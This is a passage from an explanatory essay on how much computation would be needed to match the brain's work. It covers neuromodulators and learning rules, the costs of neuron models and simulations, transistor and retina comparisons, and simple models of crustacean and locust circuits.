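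These reactions can change how easily the cell fires, how strongly its synapses act, and whether recent activity leaves a lasting change. According to *Neuromodulation and Individuality*, modulators often can't make a neuron fire by themselves, but they change how it responds to ordinary transmitters.

Noradrenaline and serotonin also come mostly from small groups of cells whose axons reach throughout the brain. Acetylcholine comes from similar long-range cells and from local ones in the striatum. The brain also uses more than 100 neuropeptides, which are small proteins. *Neuropeptide System Regulation of Prefrontal Cortex Circuitry* reports that most neurons in the cortex make neuropeptides or receptors for them.

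### One circuit with several outputs

The best-known demonstration of what modulators can do comes from crabs and lobsters. A cluster of 26 to 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the muscles that chew and filter food in the animal's stomach. Eve Marder and others kept the ganglion alive in a dish and added different modulators. The same neurons with the same connections produced rhythms that differed in speed, in when each cell fired and in which cells took part. When Marder began studying the ganglion, many neuroscientists assumed that a circuit's wiring determined its output, according to *Women in Neuroscience*.

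The review *Dopamine* explains that dopamine by itself affects the ion channels in these neurons, the strength of their synapses and where their spikes begin. Modulators can also shift a neuron from the filtering rhythm to the chewing rhythm.

A small change to a model can greatly change its function. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1, and inputs A and B provide 0.8 and 0.6. It fires only when both are active. If a modulator doubles the effect of both inputs, the neuron fires when either is active, so one multiplication changes its function from "A and B" to "A or B".

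Some modulation may also compensate for differences between animals. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* found that moderate doses of several modulators together made the filtering rhythm more alike across individual crabs. Machines running identical copies of the same weights would not need such compensation.

### Modulators as controls on learning

In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that modulators set the parameters of the brain's learning process. He started from reinforcement learning, in which a learner predicts future reward and corrects the prediction when it is wrong:

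δ = r + γV′ − V

V ← V + αδ

Here V is the reward predicted before an event, r is the reward received, and V′ is the prediction afterwards. The difference, δ, is the reward prediction error. If an animal expected 0.4, received 1 and expects nothing more, δ is 0.6. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the next prediction is 0.46.

| Modulator | Doya's proposed role |
|---|---|
| Dopamine | The prediction error, δ |
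| Acetylcholine | The learning rate, α |
| Serotonin | The weight given to later rewards, γ |
| Noradrenaline | How random the choice of action is |

If Doya is right, a machine could replace these four systems with four numbers. The scheme is probably too simple, because each modulator has many other effects, but it shows how little computation a widespread chemical signal might represent.

Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed a larger role for dopamine in 2018. They used reward prediction errors to train a recurrent network, representing the prefrontal cortex, on a long series of related tasks. In one task, based on a classic experiment with monkeys, the network chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always brought a reward, and then moved on to a new pair. After training, the researchers froze the weights. The network still had to guess on the first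 trial with each pair, but it was nearly always right after that because its ongoing activity stored which object had brought the reward. Without such a memory, a frozen network would have stayed at about 50% correct.

In this account, dopamine slowly trains a network that then learns quickly without changing its synapses. Language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from a few examples in their input. The fast learning takes no computation beyond running the network, although the earlier training can take a lot of computation.

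### Complications for the reward-error account

Recent experiments show that an influential idea from the 1990s, that dopamine signals reward prediction errors, is incomplete. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone preceded a sip of sugar water. The mice took an average of 94 trials to learn this when trials were a minute apart and 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart, so the total training time was about the same, roughly an hour and a half. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the shorter gap and 3.6 with the longer one.

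A standard model with a fixed learning rate predicts that both groups need the same number of trials. In these experiments, the learning rate was instead proportional to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for cues that came before it. The proportional rule is unlikely to hold for every interval, but a program could follow it with very little computation, by recording when the last reward arrived and doing one extra multiplication at the next.

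Dopamine also carries different signals in different brain areas. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right according to the pitch of a sound. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mice moved, and the rise shrank as their choices became predictable. Dopamine there did not respond significantly to unexpectedly large or small rewards. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the tail impaired learning. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal reinforces whatever action an animal usually takes, regardless of its value.

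Dopamine may also signal errors in predicting neutral events. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats correlated with errors in predicting cues unrelated to reward. In a rival account, described in *The phantastic organ*, dopamine represents confidence in a choice or plan. That confidence would often rise and fall with reward prediction errors.

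These findings mean that a model needs more signals, but not necessarily many more. Even computing a separate error for every neuron would be practical, because the standard method for training artificial networks already does this for each unit.

### Selecting part of a network

Modulators might also determine which neurons take part in a task. This could help with catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites what a network learned about an old one. If each task uses a different subset of neurons, learning one disrupts the others less. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* tested a simple version of this, in which a task signal turned some units on and others off. After learning a second task, the network could still do the first, while a network without the gating forgot it.

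In 2018 Nicolas Masse and colleagues tested gating by training a network on 100 tasks in a row. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a new way. For each task they switched off a random 80% of the network's hidden units. Accuracy across all 100 tasks was about 61% with gating alone and 82% with synaptic stabilisation alone, which slows changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. With both, it was 95%. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) therefore presents gating mainly as a partner for changes within synapses.

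Stabilisation alone can also fail. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) trained recurrent networks on four tasks in sequence and found no strength of stabilisation that let the networks learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

Masse's network needed an input identifying the current task. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) removed this requirement by using dendrite-inspired units to identify the task from the data and select a subset of the network. With many tasks, this method performed significantly better than Masse's gating alone and slightly worse than gating with stabilisation.

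Gating can also reduce computation. If a fifth of the units in each of two layers are active, only 4% of the connections between the layers are in use.

In *NeuMoSync*, Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible system. For every input, a controller gives each neuron four numbers, which adjust its weights, its response to negative input, its output, and how much it relies on a slowly changing copy of the network. In one test, the network had to memorise arbitrary image labels that changed with each task. The system averaged 64.7% accuracy, compared with 38.2% for a network that regularly reset little-used units.

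A standard vision transformer, which differs more from the original network, came much closer, with an average of 60.4%. But over the last tenth of the tasks it scored only 47.2%, while NeuMoSync reached 69.3%. Central control therefore helped mostly by preserving the network's ability to learn.

The controller contained only 5 to 8% of the parameters in most of these networks, but this understates how much computation it needs, because it applies most of its parameters separately to every neuron. In a network with 200 hidden neurons, that could take about ten times as much arithmetic as the network itself. Neuromodulators in the brain mostly change more slowly than once per input, so a machine that imitated them could run its controller less often.

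### The argument that matching modulators is cheap

Most modulators are slow, affect many cells at once and carry few separate messages. Suppose a model tracks 100 chemical signals in a million patches of tissue and updates each one ten times per second:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ updates per second

A human brain is about 1.2 litres in volume, so each patch would be roughly a cubic millimetre and contain about 70,000 neurons. At ten FLOPs per update, the total is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or a hundred-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵.

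Neuropeptides are released especially rarely. *Neurotransmitters and peptides* (2008) calculated that a typical release site in the neurohypophysis, the part of the pituitary gland that releases hormones made in the brain, needs several hundred spikes to release one vesicle. Carlsmith quotes a figure of about 400, so at 1 Hz a site would release one vesicle about every seven minutes. The rate in the cortex could differ, but suppose every synapse in the brain released peptides this often. Then 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second would cause 2.5 × 10¹¹ releases per second. Even at 1,000 FLOPs each, these would add only a quarter to Carlsmith's central estimate.

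Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, thinks such global signals may be very important to how a model works without adding much computation.

### What could make it expensive

A cubic millimetre may be far too coarse a unit for tracking neuromodulators. Dopamine concentrations change over micrometres, and only about a quarter of the swellings on a dopamine axon seem able to release it. *Localization of chemical synapses and modulatory release sites in the cardiac ganglion* notes that the same modulator can affect a circuit differently depending on where and how it is released. The table has the same 100 signals and ten updates per second, but at more locations.

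| Where the model tracks each signal | Number of places | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic millimetres | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Cubes 10 micrometres wide | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |

Cells also respond differently to the same chemical. Dopamine, for example, can excite one cell and inhibit another. There are five types of receptor for dopamine, nine for noradrenaline and 14 for serotonin. But a model could store which receptors each cell has and calculate only their combined effect, rather than a separate response to each of the 100 signals.

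Some neuromodulator effects are too fast to capture with ten updates per second. Özçete and colleagues describe how acetylcholine in the striatum can trigger spikes in dopamine axons, which then release dopamine after about ten milliseconds. One type of serotonin receptor responds within a few milliseconds. A model could handle these effects spike by spike, like ordinary synaptic signals.

Slow processes may also be harder to separate from fast ones than the simple calculation assumes. Marder told Carlsmith that neuroscientists separate them partly because of the limits of experiments and models, and that the two interact. Matching the reactions inside cells could also take a lot of compute. Carlsmith cites Upinder Bhalla's suggestion that each neuron performs about a million chemical "computations" per second. That makes 10¹⁷ per second for 10¹¹ neurons, though not all of this chemistry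 might affect behaviour.

A machine can usually avoid recalculating every modulator at every synapse, so the last row of the table need not be a serious problem. If a modulator changes all of a neuron's inputs by the same factor, the program can add them first and multiply the total once. If it affects only one class of synapse, the program can keep a separate total for that class. Even applying a different factor to every spike takes only one more multiplication per spike, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. As with transmitter release, matching the brain takes a lot of compute when each synapse has a rapidly changing mixture of signals that matters to the result.

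### Glia

The same questions apply to glia. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes add up evidence that the animal's actions are not working and then make it stop trying. Astrocytes can detect activity at single synapses and sometimes respond within about 120 milliseconds, but most of their calcium signals take seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom, quoted in AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, argue that a model could therefore update astrocytes less often than neurons.

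The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if a glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would roughly double. Carlsmith points out that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests it does less signalling. If astrocytes had to update a separate signal at every synapse once per second, that would add 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ updates per second.

### How much computation learning takes

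Many modulators affect learning, so some of their cost may already be in the allowance for it. The simplest learning rules are Hebbian, which means that a synapse changes according to activity on its two sides:

Δw = η × x × y

Here w is the synaptic strength, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η sets the size of the change. Calculating the change and adding it to w takes three FLOPs. Carlsmith gives three to five for rules of this kind.

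A Hebbian rule can't tell whether the activity led to anything good. A three-factor rule solves this by adding a modulator, M. Each synapse keeps a fading trace, e, of recent activity, and changes only if the modulator arrives before the trace is gone:

e ← λe + xy

Δw = η × M × e

Suppose a mouse presses a lever and gets food a second later. The synapses that helped cause the press still have traces when dopamine rises, so they strengthen. The traces decay at each step, and an update takes about six FLOPs.

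Because the traces fade at a known rate, the program can wait to update each one until a spike arrives, using one running total of recent dopamine for each patch of tissue. At perhaps ten FLOPs per spike, this takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's allowance for learning. Updating all 10¹⁴ synapses every millisecond would take 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Artificial networks usually learn by gradient descent, which works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The network runs forwards to produce an answer, then sends the error backwards through its connections. Carlsmith estimates that a network that learns needs about twice as much computation as one that doesn't, assuming the forward and backward passes need equal amounts. Engineers often count the backward pass as two forward passes, which makes the total three times as much. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain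 does anything similar.

A learning rule can need less computation per update but more overall. Node perturbation makes random changes to a network's activity and keeps those that bring reward, which takes less computation per step than gradient descent. But like exploration through noisy synapses, it needs many more attempts in larger networks to determine which changes helped. Blake Richards, another of Carlsmith's experts, thinks humans learn from too little data for the brain to rely on this method.

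Second-order learning methods need far more computation per step because they also measure how the error curves as weights change, which can require calculations involving pairs of weights. Paul Christiano thinks it very implausible that the brain does this. Konrad Kording raised the possibility that the brain also learns by adjusting its ion channels, which are much more numerous than synapses. If so, learning would take more computation than estimates based on synapses imply.

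### Running a mechanism and discovering it

A mechanism can be hard to discover even if it takes little computation to run. Burke's rule for spacing rewards needs one multiplication, but researchers had studied dopamine and learning for decades before they found it. Nobody knows all the rules that modulators follow, or which of those rules a machine would need. This makes a brain-like system harder to build, but it doesn't raise the FLOP/s needed to run one.

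A computer search for good rules can take a lot of compute. Trying every combination of ten values for each of Doya's four quantities would take 10,000 training runs. At 10²⁴ FLOP per run, the estimate for 30 years of human learning, the search would take 10²⁸ FLOP. Engineers avoid most of this compute by testing settings on smaller models and ruling out poor ones early, but the results don't always carry over to large models.

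Evolution did a similar search over hundreds of millions of years. Each person inherits the receptors, release sites and learning rules it found, so the estimate for a human lifetime includes the computation needed to use them but not the search that produced them.

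## Is the cost of simulating a neuron the cost of replacing it?

A program can represent a neuron as a single threshold, or as a branching cell with many kinds of ion channel. By one estimate, a detailed model takes 100 billion times as much computation as the simplest one. Much of this extra computation may be unnecessary in a machine that only has to do the neuron's job. Computer chips and the retina help show how much is unnecessary, because people understand both better than they understand most of the brain.

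### Neuron models from simple to detailed

Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the operations that common models need to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. Carlsmith scaled several models up to 10¹¹ neurons and made rough estimates for the first and last rows of the table.

| Model | What it reproduces | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
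|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | A firing rate that rises once the input passes a threshold | 1 per 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Inputs that add up and fade, and steady spiking | 5 per ms | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | The firing patterns of known types of cortical neuron | 13 per ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Ion currents and the shape of each spike | 1,200 per ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Multi-compartment | Ion currents and voltages throughout the dendrites | perhaps 10¹⁰ per ms | perhaps 10²⁴ |

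Izhikevich listed 20 features of real neurons, such as firing in bursts, slowing down during a steady input, and firing when inhibition ends. The leaky integrate-and-fire model has only three of them. His own model can produce all 20, though not all at once, because some rule out others. It has two equations:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, I is the input, and u is a slower variable that pulls the voltage back down. When v reaches 30, the model records a spike, resets v to c and adds d to u. The constants a, b, c and d determine the type of neuron. With a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65 and d = 8, the model fires repeatedly but gradually slows, like a typical excitatory cell. Changing c to −50 and d to 2 makes it fire in bursts.

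The Hodgkin–Huxley model, published in 1952, describes how sodium and potassium channels open and close. It takes about 90 times as many operations as Izhikevich's model, because it uses ten times as many steps, each 0.1 milliseconds long, to trace the rise and fall of each spike, and does nine times as much arithmetic at each step. The shape of a spike affects transmitter release at some synapses, but in most models of the brain only its timing matters. Paul Christiano told Open Philanthropy that it is hard to think of any function for which the extra detail would make the model a better building block than a simpler one. Carlsmith also thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary.

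The operation counts depend on how accurately a program solves the equations. With time steps short enough for accurate solutions, the Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich models can take similar amounts of computation. *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020) lists a different view as widely accepted, that the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes a prohibitive amount of computation and Izhikevich's is as efficient as the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

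Even a simple model can take a lot of computation if its time steps are very short. In 1998 David Hansel and colleagues found that standard methods needed very small steps to reproduce how large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise. With steps of 0.001 milliseconds, the figure in the second row of the table would rise to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the Hodgkin–Huxley figure. A machine would need such short steps only if the brain's abilities depended on equally precise timing.

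The last row is the least certain. It describes a layer 5 cell from the rat cortex, the same type that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated with a deep network. That network took about 10⁷ FLOPs per millisecond and ran roughly 2,000 times faster than the detailed model, so Carlsmith multiplied its FLOPs by 1,000. But running time is a poor measure of the number of operations, because some programs use a computer's capacity much better than others.

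Counting the operations directly gives a figure much lower than 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The detailed model divides the cell into about 640 compartments. If each compartment takes as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the cell needs about 770,000 FLOPs per millisecond, and 10¹¹ such cells need 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Extra types of ion channel and shorter time steps might raise this by a factor of 10 or 100, but probably not by the factor of 10,000 needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

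Even with the lower count, the detailed model takes about 40 times as much computation as the Branch-ELM, the smallest of the networks that imitated this type of cell. With Carlsmith's count, the ratio is about 500,000. With either count, most of the detailed model's computation is unnecessary for predicting when the model fires.

### Simulating more of the brain in more detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²⁵ for a model that includes the chemistry of metabolism, 10²⁷ for one that tracks the states of protein complexes, and 10⁴³ for one that models single molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on copying brains into computers, most participants seemed to think the necessary level of detail was somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor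 of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop may not be typical of neuroscientists.

Existing simulations have to trade detail against size. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

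Fugaku's capacity is about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the simulation used at most 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per neuron for each simulated second. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. The true figure is probably much lower, because programs rarely use a supercomputer's full capacity.

Simulations with simpler neurons can be much larger. Researchers at the Jülich research centre in Germany reported in late 2025 that a network of 20 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex, could run on the supercomputer JUPITER. That is roughly 2,000 times as many neurons as in the mouse simulation.

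Neither simulation can do what a mouse or a person does. Researchers usually judge such models by their activity instead. In a standard test that Senk (2026) describes, they check that the statistics of a simulated cortical circuit's activity match reference data, then measure the simulation's speed relative to real time and its energy use per synaptic event. A simulation can pass this test without performing any task, so researchers can't use it to learn which details a thinking machine would need.

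### Counting transistors

Digital chips show how misleading a count of small components can be. Nvidia's V100, a chip used for AI, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick:

2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The V100's actual capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this method overestimates it by a factor of 200,000. Many transistors work together on each calculation. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has more than 20,000 of them, and the chip also needs transistors to store and move data. Many transistors also do not switch at a given clock tick. Christiano suggests testing methods of estimating the brain's computation by applying them to a V100, for which a sound method should give 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

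Actual simulations of chips can be just as inefficient. The MOS 6502, a processor in early Apple and Atari machines, ran at about a million ticks per second. Carlsmith describes a program that simulated its transistors at about 1,000 ticks per second. The computer running the program had a clock roughly 1,000 times faster than the original chip's, so simulating each tick of the 6502 took about a million ticks of the newer computer.

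Ordinary emulators for old video games avoid most of this work by reproducing each instruction's effect on the processor's memory and ignoring the transistors, so a modern computer can run the games faster than the original machine did. A programmer could save more computation by rewriting a game for the new computer without imitating the 6502. The transistor simulation corresponds to simulation cost, the emulator to functional cost, and the best possible rewritten game to the true minimum.

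An engineer can write the emulator because the 6502's instructions are public. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods could reveal how the chip works without knowledge of those instructions. The simulation it used was based on a map of all 3,510 main transistors, recorded every voltage, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The chip's "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

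One method was to disable transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games ran, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the rest affected only one game. But each transistor does only a small step in a general operation, such as adding two numbers, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

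Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity matched the brightness of the latest pixel, and for patterns shared by many transistors. They found real structure in the data, but these methods did not show how the chip processes information. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering because the interventions failed to explain the processor's operations, even though those operations can be drawn as a flow chart.

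The experiment also shows that measuring overhead by removing parts can mislead. About 45% of the transistors could fail individually without stopping a game, but this does not mean that the chip would work if they all failed at once. Some may matter only when others fail, or for tasks the experiment did not include. The same problem applies to studies of people with missing brain tissue.

### What the retina needs to compute

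The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the few parts of the brain's visual system whose task is fairly well known. About 100 million light-sensitive cells supply its input, and about a million ganglion cells send the results to the rest of the brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated its computation in 1988 from his experience with robot vision. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, that each detection takes about 100 calculations, and that it repeats them ten times per second:

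10⁶ ganglion cells × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second

Newer estimates come from artificial networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells. In 2017 Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained a recurrent network on recordings from primate retinas, and it captured about 80% of the variance that a model could explain. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a convolutional network for salamander retinas. Its predictions correlated above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 between repeated responses of the same cells. Carlsmith calculated how much computation these networks would need for a human retina.

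| Estimate | Updates per second | Operations per cell per update | Operations per second for the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10 | 100 | 10⁹ |
| Convolutional network | 100 | about 90,000 | 10¹³ |
| Recurrent network | 1,200 | about 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |

The networks use about 1,000 times as many operations per update as Moravec's method, and update 10 to 120 times as often. Part of this difference comes from retinal functions that Moravec left out. The retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash did not occur, and suppress its output during rapid eye movements. It also adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion, but adaptation explains none of the difference, because the networks leave it out too. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture this adaptation.

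Suppose the missing functions require 20 times as many operations per update, and the retina needs 50 updates per second because people can see flicker up to about that rate. Moravec's figure would then rise 100-fold, to 10¹¹. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, but even with this generous allowance, the figures for the networks would still be 100 to 1,000 times higher.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the networks. The convolutional network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s whether it predicts the responses of a few cells or thousands, because the cells share most of its calculations. That is 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell for ten cells and about 10⁷ for 2,500. Carlsmith used the lower figure, but he assigned all of the recurrent network's computation to one cell, although Batty and colleagues had designed it to be shared.

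EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that Carlsmith describes, does more than the convolutional retina model with less computation. It needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to identify objects in ten images per second, each with about 150,000 input values. The retina model does not identify objects, and it uses twice as much computation on a patch with 2,500 values.

This comparison suggests that much of the retinal networks' computation is unnecessary for useful vision, though a classifier may not reproduce everything the retina sends to the brain. But researchers tested the retinal networks on a narrow range of black-and-white images, and matching every response of a human retina might require larger networks.

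Extending these figures to the whole brain adds further uncertainty. The brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Moravec used a factor of 100,000, based on mass and volume, and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Across the full range of factors, his retina estimate gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Most of the brain also has more feedback and learns more than the retina, so Carlsmith treats both sets of results as weak evidence.

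### Counts that are too low

The chip examples show that a count of components can be far too high, but the size of the error does not carry over to brains. Nothing about neurons justifies dividing Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the V100's factor of 200,000, which would give 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, less than an ordinary phone can do. Carlsmith's formula also avoids one of the errors in the transistor count, because it counts only synapses that receive a spike. Counting every transistor at every clock tick is more like updating every synapse every millisecond.

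Chips also have a known hierarchy: transistors form logic gates, gates form arithmetic units, and programs control those units. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised in a similar way. If the brain has no such modules, there may be no equivalent of the video game emulator that reproduces its behaviour with much less computation.

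Too coarse a description can make the count too low. Suppose someone treats a V100 as one unit and counts one operation for every number that leaves it. The chip can exchange about 3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second with other chips, or 1.5 × 10¹¹ two-byte numbers. The count would be about 700 times lower than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, because the chip does many calculations for each number it sends.

Counting one operation per spike could similarly underestimate a neuron's work if its dendrites do many calculations before it fires. The transistor example alone therefore doesn't justify lowering an estimate. Comparing the detailed cell model directly with the Branch-ELM provides better evidence, because it tests how much of a neuron's physical detail affects its output.

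### Operations that physics makes cheap

An estimate could also be too low because the brain may use physical processes that are hard to reproduce with digital arithmetic. Rahul Sarpeshkar gives the example of addition. When two wires carrying currents join, the current in the combined wire is their sum, so an analog circuit can add two numbers with a single wire. A digital circuit needs about 240 transistors to add two eight-bit numbers. Sarpeshkar says multiplication takes 4 to 8 transistors in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one.

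In a neuron, currents from thousands of synapses combine as they flow towards the cell body, and the voltage fades as charge leaks through the membrane. A digital model has to add each input and repeatedly recalculate the voltage.

This explains how a brain can do so much on 20 watts, but it doesn't necessarily raise the FLOP estimate. Adding two currents still counts as one addition, however little energy it takes. The estimate would be too low only if a physical process did the equivalent of many FLOPs at once and the brain used the result. For example, Christiano considers the possibility that proteins could directly multiply large matrices, in which case each multiplication could replace thousands of digital operations.

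Nobody has found proteins in the brain that do this. Noise also limits what analog signals can represent. The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimates that a neuron's voltage has a precision of only 6 to 7 bits, or about 100 distinguishable levels. Errors can build up in an analog calculation, whereas digital circuits can restore a signal to 0 or 1 after every step.

The brain's energy supply also makes a very large amount of hidden computation unlikely. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP per second. Christiano is very confident that it needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP, which would limit it to the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. His figure is a judgement about how efficient cells can be, not a physical law. But to do as much useful computation as the detailed simulation's 10²⁴ FLOP/s, the brain would have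 to get the equivalent of 5,000 FLOPs from each ATP molecule.

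## When have simple models reproduced what a real circuit does?

If a simple model can do a circuit's job, the job doesn't require the biological detail that the model leaves out. Researchers have tested this most closely in crustaceans and insects, where they can find the same neurons in every individual of a species. Some of these models predict experiments surprisingly well. But nobody has simulated the full behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, whose wiring diagram has been available since 1986.

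### The lobster's stomach rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion, the small cluster of neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach, produces a rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. In lobsters, each cycle takes about 1.5 seconds. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how much the neurons and synapses can vary without disrupting this rhythm.

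The researchers reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven inhibitory synapses by merging similar cells, leaving out two cell types and ignoring the cells' branches. Each model neuron still had eight kinds of ion current, so it was closer to a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron than to a simple spiking one. They tried every combination of five or six settings for each neuron and synapse, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

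About 20% of the model circuits fired in the right order. Only 2.2% also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures of timing, such as the length of each burst. In these 452,516 circuits, six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to extremely strong, but the seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

A machine could therefore produce the rhythm without copying any particular lobster's settings, but it couldn't use arbitrary ones, because almost 98% of the combinations failed. Average settings can fail too. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed that a model neuron with the average properties of several similar neurons may behave differently from all of them.

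Much simpler model neurons may be enough to reproduce the rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes networks with only 15 parameters whose neurons fire in the same order as those in the real circuit. Seven of those parameters varied across more than 94% of their allowed range.

But the real ganglion must also change its rhythm correctly in response to neuromodulators, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could rule out many of their circuits. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can determine how much real circuits vary.

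### The locust's collision detector

A large neuron called the LGMD (lobula giant movement detector) helps locusts escape from approaching objects. In 1995 Nicholas Hatsopoulos, Fabrizio Gabbiani and Gilles Laurent reported in *Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron* that a short formula describes its firing rate:

rate ∝ θ′ × e^(−αθ)

Here θ is the angle that the object takes up in the locust's view, θ′ is how fast that angle is growing, and α is a constant. As the object approaches, θ′ rises and pushes the rate up, while the second factor shrinks and pulls it down. For an object that approaches at constant speed, the rate peaks when

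tan(θ/2) = 1/α

The object's speed and true size do not appear in this equation, so the peak always comes at the same angle. If α is 6.7, that angle is 17°. An object 10 centimetres wide approaching at one metre per second reaches 17° when it is about 33 centimetres away, a third of a second before it hits. In one locust, the neuron's firing peaked 25 milliseconds after objects reached 17°, whatever their size or speed.

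The neuron seems to multiply by adding logarithms. Excitation that represents the logarithm of θ′ arrives on one part of its dendrites, and inhibition that represents size arrives on others. The cell subtracts one from the other, and its firing rate then rises steeply with the resulting voltage, which approximately undoes the logarithm:

e^(log θ′ − αθ) = θ′ × e^(−αθ)

Experiments support parts of this account. When researchers blocked the inhibition with a drug, the neuron fired more and peaked later, as the formula implies. In 7 of 10 neurons, the firing rate rose roughly as the cube of the voltage, which is close to but not exactly an exponential curve.

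Other mechanisms could produce similar responses. *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes Can Explain Many Properties* proposes noisy inhibition with thresholds instead of logarithms, and *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* attributes the response to the network that supplies the neuron's input. There is therefore better evidence that the formula describes the neuron's responses than that it describes the mechanism producing them.

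Evaluating the formula takes perhaps 20 operations, or 20,000 FLOP/s with an update every millisecond. This estimate leaves out the work of finding the object's size and speed, which the formula takes as inputs. The real neuron receives signals from every facet of the eye.

The formula also omits part of what the neuron computes. Dewell and Gabbiani (2018), in *Biophysics of object segmentation in a collision-detecting neuron*, showed locusts an approaching dark object, then scrambled the positions of its pixels while keeping the brightness change at each point nearly the same. The neuron responded much less to the scrambled version, and locusts never jumped away when the image was less than 50% coherent. Blocking one type of ion channel in the dendrites removed most of this selectivity. A program can detect such patterns without ion channels, but it needs more operations than the formula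 requires.

Even so, simplified models of this neuron and its inputs have helped robots avoid collisions. This is stronger evidence than matching recorded firing rates, because the models had to perform a version of the neuron's function.

### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

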